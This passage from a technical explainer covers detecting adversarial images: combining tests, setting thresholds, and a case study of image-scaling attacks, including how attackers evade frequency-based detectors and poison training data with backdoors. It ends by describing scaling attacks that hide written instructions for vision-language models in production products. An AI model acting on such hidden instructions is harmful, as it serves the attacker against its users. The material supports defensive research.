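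Feature squeezing takes the largest of several L1 distances, so it flags an image when any one of them exceeds a shared threshold. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining two squeezing methods this way did not stop an attacker who knew about them.

### Why real tests are not independent

The 0.03% figure holds only if the tests are independent, and a confidence drop and a label flip are not. When the label flips, another class has overtaken the original one, so the original class's probability is at most 0.5. If the classifier started with a confidence of 0.95, the confidence drop must be at least 0.45. A drop test with a threshold of 0.4 will therefore flag every such image whose label flips, so a single flip can trigger both tests and outvote the pixel score.

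Pixel and prediction scores can also both be wrong about the same image. Blurring a photograph full of fine texture changes it a lot, and may also change the classifier's prediction if the classifier relied on that texture.

If the tests are not independent, three tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each can have a combined rate of 1% to 3% under the any-one rule. Under the majority vote, the combined rate can range from zero to 1.5%, because every wrong majority requires at least two individual false alarms. A rate of 1.5% is fifty times the majority-vote rate calculated for independent tests.

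Votes from shuffled copies of the same image can be strongly dependent. Chitic and colleagues made 100 shuffled copies of each of 100 clean photographs and counted a vote against a photograph each time a copy changed the label. Averaged over ten classifiers, 34.7% of copies did. If the copies behaved independently, nearly every photograph would get between 25 and 45 votes, and practically none would get more than 90. Instead, 15% of the photographs got more than 90 votes and over a third got five or fewer, so extra copies of a photograph mostly repeated the same result. Seven photographs got more than 90 votes from every classifier.

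In tests by Chitic and colleagues, a threshold of 51 votes flagged 32.7% of clean photographs and a threshold of 91 still flagged 15%, although they describe their false-positive rates as low to moderate. Raising the threshold also reduced detection of untargeted BIM images from about 84% to 59%, while detection of targeted BIM images stayed at 99%.

### Weighted sums and trained classifiers

Voting ignores how close each score is to its threshold. Suppose an image's pixel score and confidence drop are both higher than those of 98% of clean images. If each threshold is set at the 99th percentile of clean images, neither test flags the image, so both voting rules let it through. But if the two scores are independent on clean images, only about 0.08% of clean images have an average rank that high, so a weighted sum can catch this kind of image.

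The scores need a common scale before they are combined. An MSE can be in the hundreds, while a confidence drop never exceeds 1, so a plain sum would mostly reflect the MSE. One solution is to replace each score with its rank among clean images, as in the example.

Tuning the weights may not help much. Kalita and Singh combined label stability with the change in top confidence, and tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. For finding the classifier's mistakes on clean images, a weight chosen on separate data gave the same AUROC as equal weights, to three decimals. Even the best weight for the test images raised AUROC by less than 0.001. Both measures come from the same predictions, so reweighting them adds little information. A pixel score differs more from these two measures, so its weight could matter more.

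A small classifier can learn the weights, along with rules such as "ignore a label flip if the original confidence was low", but it learns them for the conditions it was trained on. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to find mistakes on corrupted photographs, using the confidence of the original prediction and the stability of the copies. When the model was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of noise it was tested on, the stability features raised the AUROC by 0.13. When it was trained on every other family of corruption and tested on noise, the gain was only 0.002. When blur was the family left out, the features lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

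The best weights can change with image compression, even when the attack stays the same. When Kim, Kim and Woo combined their four filters on uncompressed images, the 3×3 median filter had by far the largest weight, 2.09. On images compressed as JPEGs at quality 80, its weight was −0.03.

Each of these rules can produce a single number: the largest rank, the count of votes, the weighted sum or the classifier's output. The simplest approach is to set one threshold on that number, using clean images held out from fitting the rule. The measured false-positive rate then accounts for any dependence between the tests.

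### A percentile of clean scores

The most common method sets the threshold using only clean images. The defender computes their scores, sorts them and puts the threshold at a high percentile. With 1,000 clean images and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, so ten images lie above it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which protects models that handle images and text, uses this method with a 2% target. The paper's reason is that nobody knows which attacks will arrive in deployment.

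The threshold is certain to give the target false-positive rate only on the images used to set it. Kim and colleagues set thresholds for targets of 1%, 2% and 3% on 1,000 clean images from one collection, and report false-positive rates of 1.0%, 2.0% and 3.0% on 1,000 images from another. Even two samples from the same collection would not normally agree this closely, so the result is a poor guide to how well percentile thresholds carry over to other images.

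Sampling error alone adds considerable uncertainty to the measured false-alarm rate. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 clean images, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 images, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

### The best split between clean and attacked images

If the defender has examples of the attack, they can choose the threshold that best separates attacked images from clean ones. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* used 6,000 clean images and 6,000 attacked ones, and picked the threshold with the highest accuracy on the training part of the data. Kim and colleagues used a similar search when they assumed the defender knew the attacker's method.

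A threshold chosen to maximise accuracy suits the attacks and the mix of clean and adversarial images used to set it. Maximising accuracy gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, and using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images assumes that half of all uploads are attacks.

Kim, Kim and Woo made this mistake in a competition to tell real photographs from deepfakes. They had two deepfake classifiers and added a rule that called an image fake if both gave it a probability above some low cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they counted the extra fakes caught and the extra real images wrongly flagged in a set of 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images:

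| Cut-off | Extra fakes caught | Extra real images flagged | Net gain in images | Net gain with 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 825 (16.5%) | 392 (19.6%) | 433 | −31 |
| 0.06 | 578 (11.6%) | 173 (8.7%) | 405 | +29 |
| 0.10 | 356 (7.1%) | 94 (4.7%) | 262 | +24 |
| 0.30 | 74 (1.5%) | 13 (0.7%) | 61 | +8 |

Kim, Kim and Woo chose a cut-off of 0.04 for its net gain of 433. But that cut-off flagged a larger share of the real images than of the fakes, and produced a net gain only because the set contained so many fakes. The last column recalculates the result for equal numbers of real and fake images, where 0.04 is the only cut-off that makes the result worse. In the competition, their system recognised 43% of the images in one group of real photographs and 57% in another. They identify the choice of cut-off as one cause, and recommend comparing rates instead of counts.

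### The conformal threshold

A conformal threshold is a percentile with a small correction that turns the target into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the theory for detecting any kind of unusual data. For a processed-copy detector, the procedure is as follows:

1. Finish the detector, including the transformations and any weights.
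2. Collect n clean images that played no part in building it. These are the calibration images.
3. Compute the score for each one and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
5. Calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α) and round up to a whole number.
6. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold. If k is larger than n, there are too few images to set one.
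7. Flag a new image if its score is above the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 1%, k is 990.99, which rounds up to 991, so the threshold is one place higher than the plain percentile. A target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration images.

If a new clean image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 scores. The detector flags the image only if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. This argument holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

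Bates and colleagues express the same rule as a p-value. For an image with score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration images scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the image if p is at most α.

The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the defender might have collected, so the false-positive rate for a particular set can exceed the target. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 1%, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. *RPP* (2026), which uses a conformal threshold to find poisoned training images, gives a bound of α + 1/(n + 1) and presents it as though it held for every calibration set. The reasoning of Bates and colleagues implies that such a bound can hold only on average.

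Bates and colleagues also construct a stronger version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 95%, but it catches fewer outliers. For a single target, a standard binomial calculation shows that a defender with 1,000 calibration images has to use the 996th smallest score instead of the 991st to be at least 95% sure that the true rate is no more than 1%.

The rule also doesn't limit how many attacks the detector misses. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the guarantee but catch only 1% of attacks.

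The false-alarm guarantee also doesn't cover clean images of a different kind, or a calibration set that isn't clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that stray outliers in the calibration set usually raise the threshold, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than intended but misses more attacks. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 calibration images are unnoticed attacks with the 20 highest scores. If the threshold is the 991st smallest score, only nine of those attacks score above it, and the detector would miss about half of all similar attacks. Stray images with unusually low scores instead lower the threshold and increase false alarms. That could happen with strong PGD attacks, whose predictions can be more stable than those of clean images.

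### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives one million images, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector correctly flags 99 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images. Fewer than 1% of its roughly 10,100 alarms are real.

Better detection hardly changes this, because catching every attack would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, but the rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. A test on 1,000 clean images can't confirm a rate that low, because it could produce no false alarms even if the true rate were about 0.3%.

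The majority vote may greatly reduce false alarms, depending on how independent the tests are. If they are independent, the false alarm rate would be 0.03%, or only about 300 false alarms. In the worst case for dependent tests, the rate would be 1.5%, or about 15,000, which is more than a single test produces.

Instead of fixing the false-positive rate, an operator can try to limit the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Given an acceptable share q and a batch of m images, it sorts the images' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is no more than i × q/m, and flags every image up to that position. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets.

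However, this method needs many clean images, because with n calibration images a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With a million uploads, 100 attacks and q = 10%, the attacks need p-values of around 0.00001, which takes roughly 100,000 calibration images. The attacks would also have to score higher than nearly all of those images.

### What an alarm triggers

The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what the system does with a flagged image. If the service in the example rejects flagged uploads, it turns away 101 legitimate images for every attack it stops. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 101 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected image. This is probably not the case for a photo-sharing site, but it might be for a system that opens doors by recognising faces, especially if a wrongly rejected person can try again.

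A false alarm does less harm when it goes to human review, but reviewing takes time. At 30 seconds per image, checking 10,100 alarms to find 99 attacks takes about 84 hours. Adversarial images are designed to look normal, so the reviewer needs to see the classifier's label as well as the image. For an image-scaling attack, they also need the shrunken version.

If a second model checks the images that the first stage flags, the first stage can raise many more false alarms, because each one only adds computing time. A fast detector might pass on 5% of clean images, about 50,000 in the example, to a slower check such as a diffusion model. If the slower check wrongly flags 1% of them, 500 false alarms remain, but it might wrongly flag 20%, or 10,000, because these images already triggered one detector. Its false-positive rate therefore has to be measured on clean images that the first stage flagged,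 not on ordinary ones.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* warns that relying on the processed copy's label alone gives attackers new openings. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who sets every pixel of an image to either 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person. Rounding to 1 bit turns the two values into black and white, so the copy can show any picture the attacker likes. Comparing the predictions for the image and its copy easily detects this attack, but a system that responds to the alarm by adopting the copy's label gives the attacker the label they wanted.

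### When image quality changes

All these thresholds rely on future clean images resembling past ones. Kim, Kim and Woo's July 2026 study describes a case where they didn't. For the deepfake competition, they made 1,002 fake faces and altered them using PGD at a budget of 2/255 to fool twelve deepfake classifiers at once. The attack simulated JPEG compression at every step so that the perturbations would survive it. They then tried to detect such attacks and checked their detectors on the competition's 24,404 test images.

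Their first detector used three crops and eight classifiers to produce 24 numbers per image. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 1,001 images. On another 1,001 images, it flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes.

On the competition images, the same detector with the same threshold gave these false-positive rates:

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-positive rate |
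|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The six groups contain 6,002 of the 24,404 images, and the overall false-positive rate across them is about 27%. That rate depends on the mix of image qualities, so it is a poor guide to the rate on any other service. The organisers did not say how they had processed the images, so Kim, Kim and Woo estimated the quality from the visible block edges that JPEG leaves. Some images may be in the wrong group, but the trend is far too strong to be explained by such errors.

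In a separate experiment, they altered 20 real images in several ways and compared the resulting pattern of 24 numbers with the pattern for attacked images. The detector's pattern for JPEG-compressed images was close to the pattern for attacked ones, scoring 0.92 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Random noise, blur and rotation all scored below 0.90.

So robustness to one kind of damage is weak evidence of robustness to another. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that its detector kept an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 images with random noise. The detector by Kim, Kim and Woo also wrongly flagged noisy images as adversarial less often than it did compressed images.

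Their second attempt used no processed copies. It measured how far an image's internal features lay from typical ones at five depths of a network. In a pilot with 100 images of each type, the AUROC was 1.0. On the full test set, the detector caught none of the attacks, including their own 1,002. They had recalculated the typical features from the larger and more varied collection, which made the average distance almost seven times larger, so the old threshold no longer separated attacks from normal images. The AUROC in cross-validation was still 1.0, since AUROC does not measure whether a fixed threshold is in the right place.

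The third detector, which compared an image with a median-filtered copy, failed differently. With the most responsive classifier, its AUROC for attacked face-swap images fell from 0.85 after compression at quality 95 to 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70. At quality 70, its scores no longer separated clean images from attacked ones, so no threshold could help.

When compression only shifts the scores, a defender can set a separate threshold for each quality group. Each group then needs its own calibration images, at least 99 for a conformal target of 1%. If heavily compressed images get a more lenient threshold, an attacker can compress the attack image to put it in that group, provided that the perturbation survives compression, as it was designed to in this study.

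Operators can at least notice the problem early by monitoring the overall alarm rate. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so this rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. If a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate starts to flag 5% of uploads, the operator needs to investigate, because the images have probably changed or someone is sending many attacks.

### Computing cost

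Kalita and Singh used six copies of each image, so the classifier had to run seven times, including once on the original. On a laptop graphics processor, this made classification 7.9 times slower with VGG-16, a large network, and 15.2 times slower with MobileNetV2, a small one. The slowdown is more than sevenfold because making the copies also takes time, which presumably matters more when the network is fast.

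A simple detector on small images is still fast. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, feature squeezing took 0.005 seconds, while five other detectors took between 0.012 and 0.152 seconds. Using 100 shuffled copies, as Chitic and colleagues did, took about eight seconds per photograph, 98% of it spent running the classifier.

The copies don't depend on each other, so a system with enough processors can classify them at the same time. It can also stop once the result is certain. If an alarm requires 91 votes out of 100, ten copies that keep the original label are enough to clear an image. With a two-of-three vote, the third test is unnecessary whenever the first two agree, which they do for most clean images. If any single test can raise the alarm, stopping early saves no computation on clean images, since each image has to pass every test.

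Another possible shortcut is to skip the copies when the logit margin is so large that a flip is very unlikely. Kalita and Singh's statistical guarantee identifies such images from the margin alone, and at the 5% level it covered 23% of clean images. But strong attacks also produce large margins, so a detector using this shortcut would accept many adversarial images without checking them.

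## A worked case: detecting image-scaling attacks

Pixel comparison has worked best against image-scaling attacks, because processing an attack image can turn it into a different picture. Decamouflage, a 2020 detector by Kim and colleagues, relies on this, and its published error rates were close to zero. In a stricter test three years later, some of its scores did much worse, while one that its designers had rejected did well.

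### Why shrinking reads only some pixels

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the attack to the way software shrinks images. The program computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of the pixels inside a window on the large one, then moves the window along for the next pixel. The step between windows equals the scaling ratio β, the width of the large image divided by the width of the small one. If the window is narrower than the step, the program skips the pixels between windows.

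In the paper's example, a program shrinks a row of nine pixels to two using bilinear scaling with a window two pixels wide. The first output pixel is the average of pixels 3 and 4, and the second is a copy of pixel 7. The other six pixels have no effect. Suppose all nine are light grey (a value of 200). If an attacker sets pixels 3, 4 and 7 to 20, the small image turns almost black, although two thirds of the original row is unchanged.

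In a full image the attacker needs an even smaller share of the pixels. If the window is σ pixels wide and the image shrinks equally in both directions, the share of pixels that the program reads is at most

r ≤ (σ / β)²

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel per window, so σ is 1. When it shrinks an image from 896 to 224 pixels wide, the scaling ratio β is 4 and it reads one pixel in 16. When β is 8, it reads one in 64. Attackers can raise β by uploading a larger image.

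The risk also depends on the software. Quiring and colleagues examined three widely used libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window at 1, 2 and 4 pixels for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling respectively, whatever the ratio. Pillow widened the window as the ratio increased for every method except nearest-neighbour. All three offered area scaling, which averages every pixel with equal weight and so leaves none unread for an attacker to exploit.

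To build an attack image, the attacker starts with a source picture S, such as a sheep, and a small target picture T, such as a wolf. A standard optimisation program then finds the smallest change Δ that makes S shrink to T:

minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ τ at every pixel

Here τ is a small tolerance, and every pixel of S + Δ must stay between 0 and 255. The resulting image contains a regular grid of altered pixels, which a viewer may take for faint noise. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most attacks when the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted the hidden picture.

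This calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so making the classifier more robust doesn't help. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), which introduced the attack, reports that it worked against image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the companies did not reveal how they resized images.

### How Decamouflage makes its copies

Decamouflage's simplest method is to repeat what the system will do to the image and then reverse it:

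1. Shrink the image to the classifier's input size.
2. Enlarge the result to the original size.
3. Compute the MSE or SSIM between this copy and the original.
4. Raise an alarm if the MSE is too high or the SSIM too low.

When the detector shrinks an image and enlarges it again, a clean photograph comes back slightly blurred, but a picture of a sheep with a wolf hidden in it comes back as the wolf. The detector has to shrink the image with the same algorithm as the system it protects, because a different algorithm may use different pixels and miss the hidden picture.

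The other kind of copy comes from a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the smallest value in a small window. If the window covers each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, the three dark pixels in the row of nine become five, so the hidden content takes up more of the row. Kim and colleagues also tried median and maximum filters, and found that the minimum filter revealed the hidden picture best. When the planted pixels are lighter than their surroundings, a maximum filter would presumably work better.

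Their third method looks for a repeating pattern in the image instead of comparing it with a copy. The altered pixels lie on a regular grid, so they produce extra bright points when a program breaks the image down into waves of different frequencies. Kim and colleagues flagged any image with two or more such points.

### Cut-offs and error rates

To find the cut-offs, Kim and colleagues first assumed that the defender could obtain examples of the attack. They computed scores for 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attack images, tried cut-offs midway between a clean score and an attack score, and kept the most accurate one. For rescaling, the resulting cut-offs were an MSE of 1714.96 and an SSIM of 0.61. That MSE corresponds to a typical difference of about 41 levels per pixel, far more than mild blurring causes. Clean images averaged an MSE of 219 and an SSIM of 0.91, well within both cut-offs.

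For the minimum filter, the cut-offs were an MSE of 5682.79 and an SSIM of 0.38. They are looser because this filter darkens every photograph and thickens its dark lines, so even clean photographs averaged an MSE of 1,952 and an SSIM of 0.74.

They then set the cut-offs again without attack examples, placing each at a percentile of the clean scores. They tested both versions on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from a different collection. The right-hand half of the table uses a 1% target for false positives.

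| Copy and score | Attacks missed (cut-off set with attacks) | Clean images flagged | Attacks missed (cut-off set without attacks) | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, MSE | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Rescaling, SSIM | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Minimum filter, MSE | 2.5% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Majority vote of the three methods | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

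Knowing the attack made little difference, because the clean and attack scores hardly overlapped. Rescaling alone missed almost no attacks, so the vote added little. Rescaling with MSE took about 11 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with 137 for SSIM.

Kim and colleagues ran some of the missed attack images through the services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu and Tencent, which mostly failed to recognise the hidden target. So some of the misses were attacks that would have failed anyway.

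### Two mistakes to avoid when copying the method

The printed algorithm for rescaling computes either MSE or SSIM and raises an alarm if the score is "greater than or equal to" the cut-off, which is correct only for MSE. With SSIM, it would flag a typical clean photograph scoring 0.91, because that is above the cut-off of 0.61, and would pass an attack image that turned from a sheep into a wolf and scored perhaps 0.2. The algorithm for the minimum filter has the same fault. The sentence explaining the rescaling algorithm has the opposite error, since it treats a score at or above the cut-off as a sign of no attack, which is correct only for SSIM. The program used in the experiments must have handled SSIM correctly, because a reversed test would have misclassified almost every image. Anyone who writes a detector from the printed algorithms needs to reverse the comparison for SSIM.

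Kim and colleagues are also wrong to recommend against using PSNR. They report that the PSNR values of clean and attack images overlapped heavily, but PSNR is just MSE on a logarithmic scale, so the two must separate the images equally well. An MSE cut-off of 1714.96 is the same as a PSNR cut-off of 15.8 dB.

In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) suspect an integer overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space the program set aside for it. For example, if a program stores squared differences in 8 bits, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256. A difference of 16 levels then has a square of 0 instead of 256, and a difference of 40 has a square of 64 instead of 1,600. Large errors can therefore look small, and the scores of very different images become mixed up. Converting the pixels to decimal numbers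 before subtracting avoids the problem.

### The 2023 re-test

Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested these detectors and several new ones on ImageNet photographs, with a wide range of scaling ratios. They covered seven setups: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in both OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. They kept only attack images that looked like the source and shrank to the target. This left 585 attack images per setup, to which they added 585 clean ones. They used half of the images to set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and the other half to test it.

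The table gives averages over the seven setups. The paper reports accuracy and false positives, and the share of attacks caught can be calculated from those two figures.

| Copy | Score | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | PSNR or MSE | 98.5% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Rescaling | SSIM | 76.2% | 54% | 1.5% |
| Minimum filter | SSIM | 85.2% | 72% | 1.7% |
| Minimum filter | MSE | 64.7% | 31% | 1.6% |
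| Selective median filter | SSIM | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.05% |
| Selective median filter | PSNR | 94.3% | 90% | 1.1% |

Rescaling with SSIM, which had missed at most 0.3% of attacks in the original test, now missed almost half. Its accuracy also varied between setups, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. This is probably because shrinking a large, detailed photograph destroys much of its fine structure, so some clean images also have a very low SSIM. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold has to be lower than nearly all of those scores, which lets many attacks through. PSNR depends less on fine structure and more on whether large areas have the wrong brightness, as they do when an attack turns a sheep into a wolf.

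The original count of bright points in the frequency spectrum did worst. Its accuracy was 50% with no false positives, which means it detected no attacks.

A threshold based on about 292 clean images is imprecise, because a 1% target leaves only about three of them above it. This imprecision could explain the difference between 99.7% and a perfect score, but the differences between 54%, 72% and 98% are much too large for it to explain.

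### Repairing only the pixels that matter

Quiring and colleagues introduced the selective median filter in 2020 to block attacks, not to detect them. The defender knows the scaling algorithm and the two image sizes, so they can list exactly which pixels the program will read. The filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of a surrounding window, leaving out any other pixels on the list. The window is twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio.

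With nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4, the window contains 64 pixels, and the scaler uses about four of them. The attacker had no reason to change the other 60, whose median is taken. To force that median to a chosen value, the attacker would have to change about half of the 60, and the hidden picture would begin to show.

To detect attacks, Quiring, Müller and Rieck compare the image with its repaired copy. On a clean photograph, the filter replaces a few pixels with values close to their neighbours' and leaves the rest unchanged. This changes the image much less than shrinking and re-enlarging it would, which probably explains why SSIM works so well here.

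SSIM also has an advantage over PSNR with this filter. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in 16 by 60 levels in a flat area of sky, and the filter restores every changed pixel. The MSE is only 225, because 15 pixels in 16 have no error. But the scattered pixels are the only pattern in that area, so SSIM falls to about 0.22.

The filter takes longer as the scaling ratio rises, because the number of pixels in each window grows with the square of the ratio. Quiring and colleagues also describe a faster version that picks a random neighbour instead of the median. In the 2023 test, this version's accuracy was 98.5% with SSIM and 81.5% with PSNR.

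Faint hidden pictures are harder to detect. In another experiment, Quiring, Müller and Rieck made the small image a blend of 30% target and 70% source. The selective median filter with SSIM still had an accuracy of 93.5%, but the accuracy of rescaling with PSNR fell to 60% or less. A blend this weak may not immediately change a classifier's label, but it can corrupt training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) describes an attack that blends a faint dog into many training pictures of cats, so that the network later classifies that dog as a cat. The scaling attack hides the dog from anyone who inspects the full-size pictures.

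### When the attack changes only a small area

An attacker can plant a backdoor by hiding only a small mark in training images, without replacing the whole picture. The mark later triggers a wrong label. The most common mark in the 2023 test was a black square of 225 pixels in a small image of 224 by 224, or 0.45% of its area.

The accuracy of every score based on the whole image then fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The best pixel-based methods of this kind, rescaling with PSNR and the selective median filter with SSIM, had accuracies of 49.7% and 50.2%. If the square changes each of its pixels by 100 levels, it raises the MSE of the small image by only 45. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the MSE varied among clean photographs by several times that amount.

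Quiring, Müller and Rieck therefore divided the images into overlapping patches. Their patch-clean filter makes two small images: D, from the upload as it arrived, and D′, from the upload after the selective median filter. It blurs D slightly, because the filter has already made D′ a little smoother. For each pair of matching patches it then computes

vᵢ = PSNR(Dᵢ, D′ᵢ)

and the final score is

score = |mean(v) − min(v)|

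If most patches have a PSNR of about 35 dB and one has 20 dB, the score is nearly 15, which is suspicious. A clean photograph with fine texture all over might have 25 dB in every patch, but its score would be zero because no patch stands out. The patches that worked best in the test were 44 pixels wide and 11 pixels apart, so the square covered at most about 12% of a patch.

The targeted patch-clean filter works on the full-size image instead. Let A be the upload, A′ the repaired copy, and Ψ the operation that keeps only the pixels that the scaling program reads. For each patch, the method lists the differences

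uᵢ = |Ψ(A′ᵢ) − Ψ(Aᵢ)|

and takes a quantile q of that list, written q(uᵢ). The score is

score = |max(q(u)) − mean(q(u))|

where the maximum and mean run over all the patches. Quiring, Müller and Rieck used the 60% quantile and patches 22 pixels wide. At that quantile, a few odd pixels have little influence, and a patch stands out only if more than about 40% of the pixels that matter in it have changed noticeably.

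The patch-clean filter had an accuracy of 75.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%, and the targeted version had an accuracy of 76.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. These figures imply that each caught just over half of the attacks. The paper's introduction says that such methods detect "at least three out of four attacks", apparently because it treats accuracy as the detection rate.

The targeted version's accuracy depended heavily on the scaling algorithm. It was 86% for nearest-neighbour scaling, 77% to 81% for bilinear and only 56% to 62% for bicubic. Bicubic scaling uses more pixels, so the filter has to repair more of the image and has fewer untouched pixels to repair it with. Accuracy also depended on the mark, with both patch methods falling to about 68% for a multicoloured square.

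Patch scores can't replace whole-image scores. On attacks that replaced the entire picture, the patch-clean filter had an accuracy of 50%, because every patch differed about equally and the worst one no longer stood out. The targeted version had an accuracy of 96.5% on those attacks. A defender worried about both kinds of attack could run the selective median filter once and compute both a whole-image SSIM and a patch score.

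### Attackers who know the detector

The most accurate detectors in the 2023 test looked for the repeating pattern that planted pixels leave in the frequency spectrum, rather than comparing pixels. Quiring, Müller and Rieck calculated where the pattern's peaks had to be from the sizes of the two images, which Kim and colleagues did not do. One method, peak spectrum, measured how strong the spectrum was at those places. Another, peak distance, measured how far the strongest nearby peak lay from the expected place. When the attack changed the whole picture, peak spectrum was 99.9% accurate and peak distance 100%. For the small black square, their accuracies were 89.8% and 81.0%, respectively.

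Both methods failed once the attacker took them into account. The attacker evades peak spectrum by weakening the spectrum at the expected places, and evades peak distance by adding false peaks elsewhere. The table shows how often the attack still worked and how closely the altered image matched its source.

| Detector and attack | Area changed | Detector's accuracy | Attacks that still worked | PSNR with the source |
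|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum, ordinary attack | Whole picture | 99.9% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| Peak spectrum, peaks cut to 20% | Whole picture | 63.1% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Peak distance, false peaks added | Whole picture | 61.9% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |
| Peak spectrum, ordinary attack | Small square | 87.1% | 77.6% | 43.7 dB |
| Peak spectrum, peaks cut to 20% | Small square | 48.5% | 77.4% | 34.4 dB |
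| Peak distance, false peaks added | Small square | 33.0% | 82.7% | 22.8 dB |

The figures fit a test with twice as many attack images as clean ones, where a detector that flags nothing would be 33% accurate. If the test had that mix, peak distance caught about 43% of the attacks on the whole picture and almost none of those on a small area. Peak spectrum caught about 45% of the whole-picture attacks and 23% of the small-area ones.

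Images altered to evade detection lost brightness and contrast, although a viewer could still recognise the source picture. JPEG compression was a poor way to evade the detectors. At quality 50, it ruined about three quarters of the attacks that replaced the whole picture, and peak spectrum was still 96% accurate.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck expect pixel-based detectors to hold up better, but they support this with an argument, not an attack experiment. For rescaling, they argue that the attack works because shrinking ignores most of the large image. Enlarging doesn't have this weakness because it uses every pixel of the small image, usually several times, which they checked in the code of all three libraries. So if the small image shows a wolf, the enlarged copy must too, and it can't match a picture of a sheep.

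This is convincing when the source and target are very different, but an attacker can make them more alike. In the faint-blend experiment, rescaling with PSNR already fails for that reason, even without a deliberate attempt to evade it. An attacker could also search for a source and target with similar colours and layout, which would reduce the pixel difference while leaving the label wrong.

A similar evasion has already worked against a weaker score. *Seeing is Not Believing* suggested comparing histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness, before and after rescaling. Quiring and Rieck adjusted the target's brightness values to match the source's before hiding the target, then kept the pairs that matched best. This greatly reduced the detection of faint blends. A histogram ignores where the pixels are, so two quite different pictures can have the same histogram. MSE and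 PSNR compare each position separately, which makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

The selective median filter has more experimental support. In the 2020 tests, attackers who knew about the filter could not control its output without leaving obvious marks on the image. But those tests measured whether the filter blocked the attack, and the attackers were not also trying to keep a detection score below a threshold.

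Quiring, Müller and Rieck acknowledge another weakness of patch scores, which is that an attacker could spread the mark over several patches so that none looks unusual. They did not test this because it would require a new kind of backdoor.

All of these arguments also depend on the attacker hiding a different picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead hid an adversarial perturbation in the pixels that scaling samples. They found that neither median filtering nor any of Decamouflage's three methods stopped the attacker from benefiting.

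### Instructions hidden from the user

Newer systems often pass images to vision-language models, which can read text in a picture and act on it. An attacker can hide a written instruction for these models instead of a wolf. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on the AI agent Genspark.

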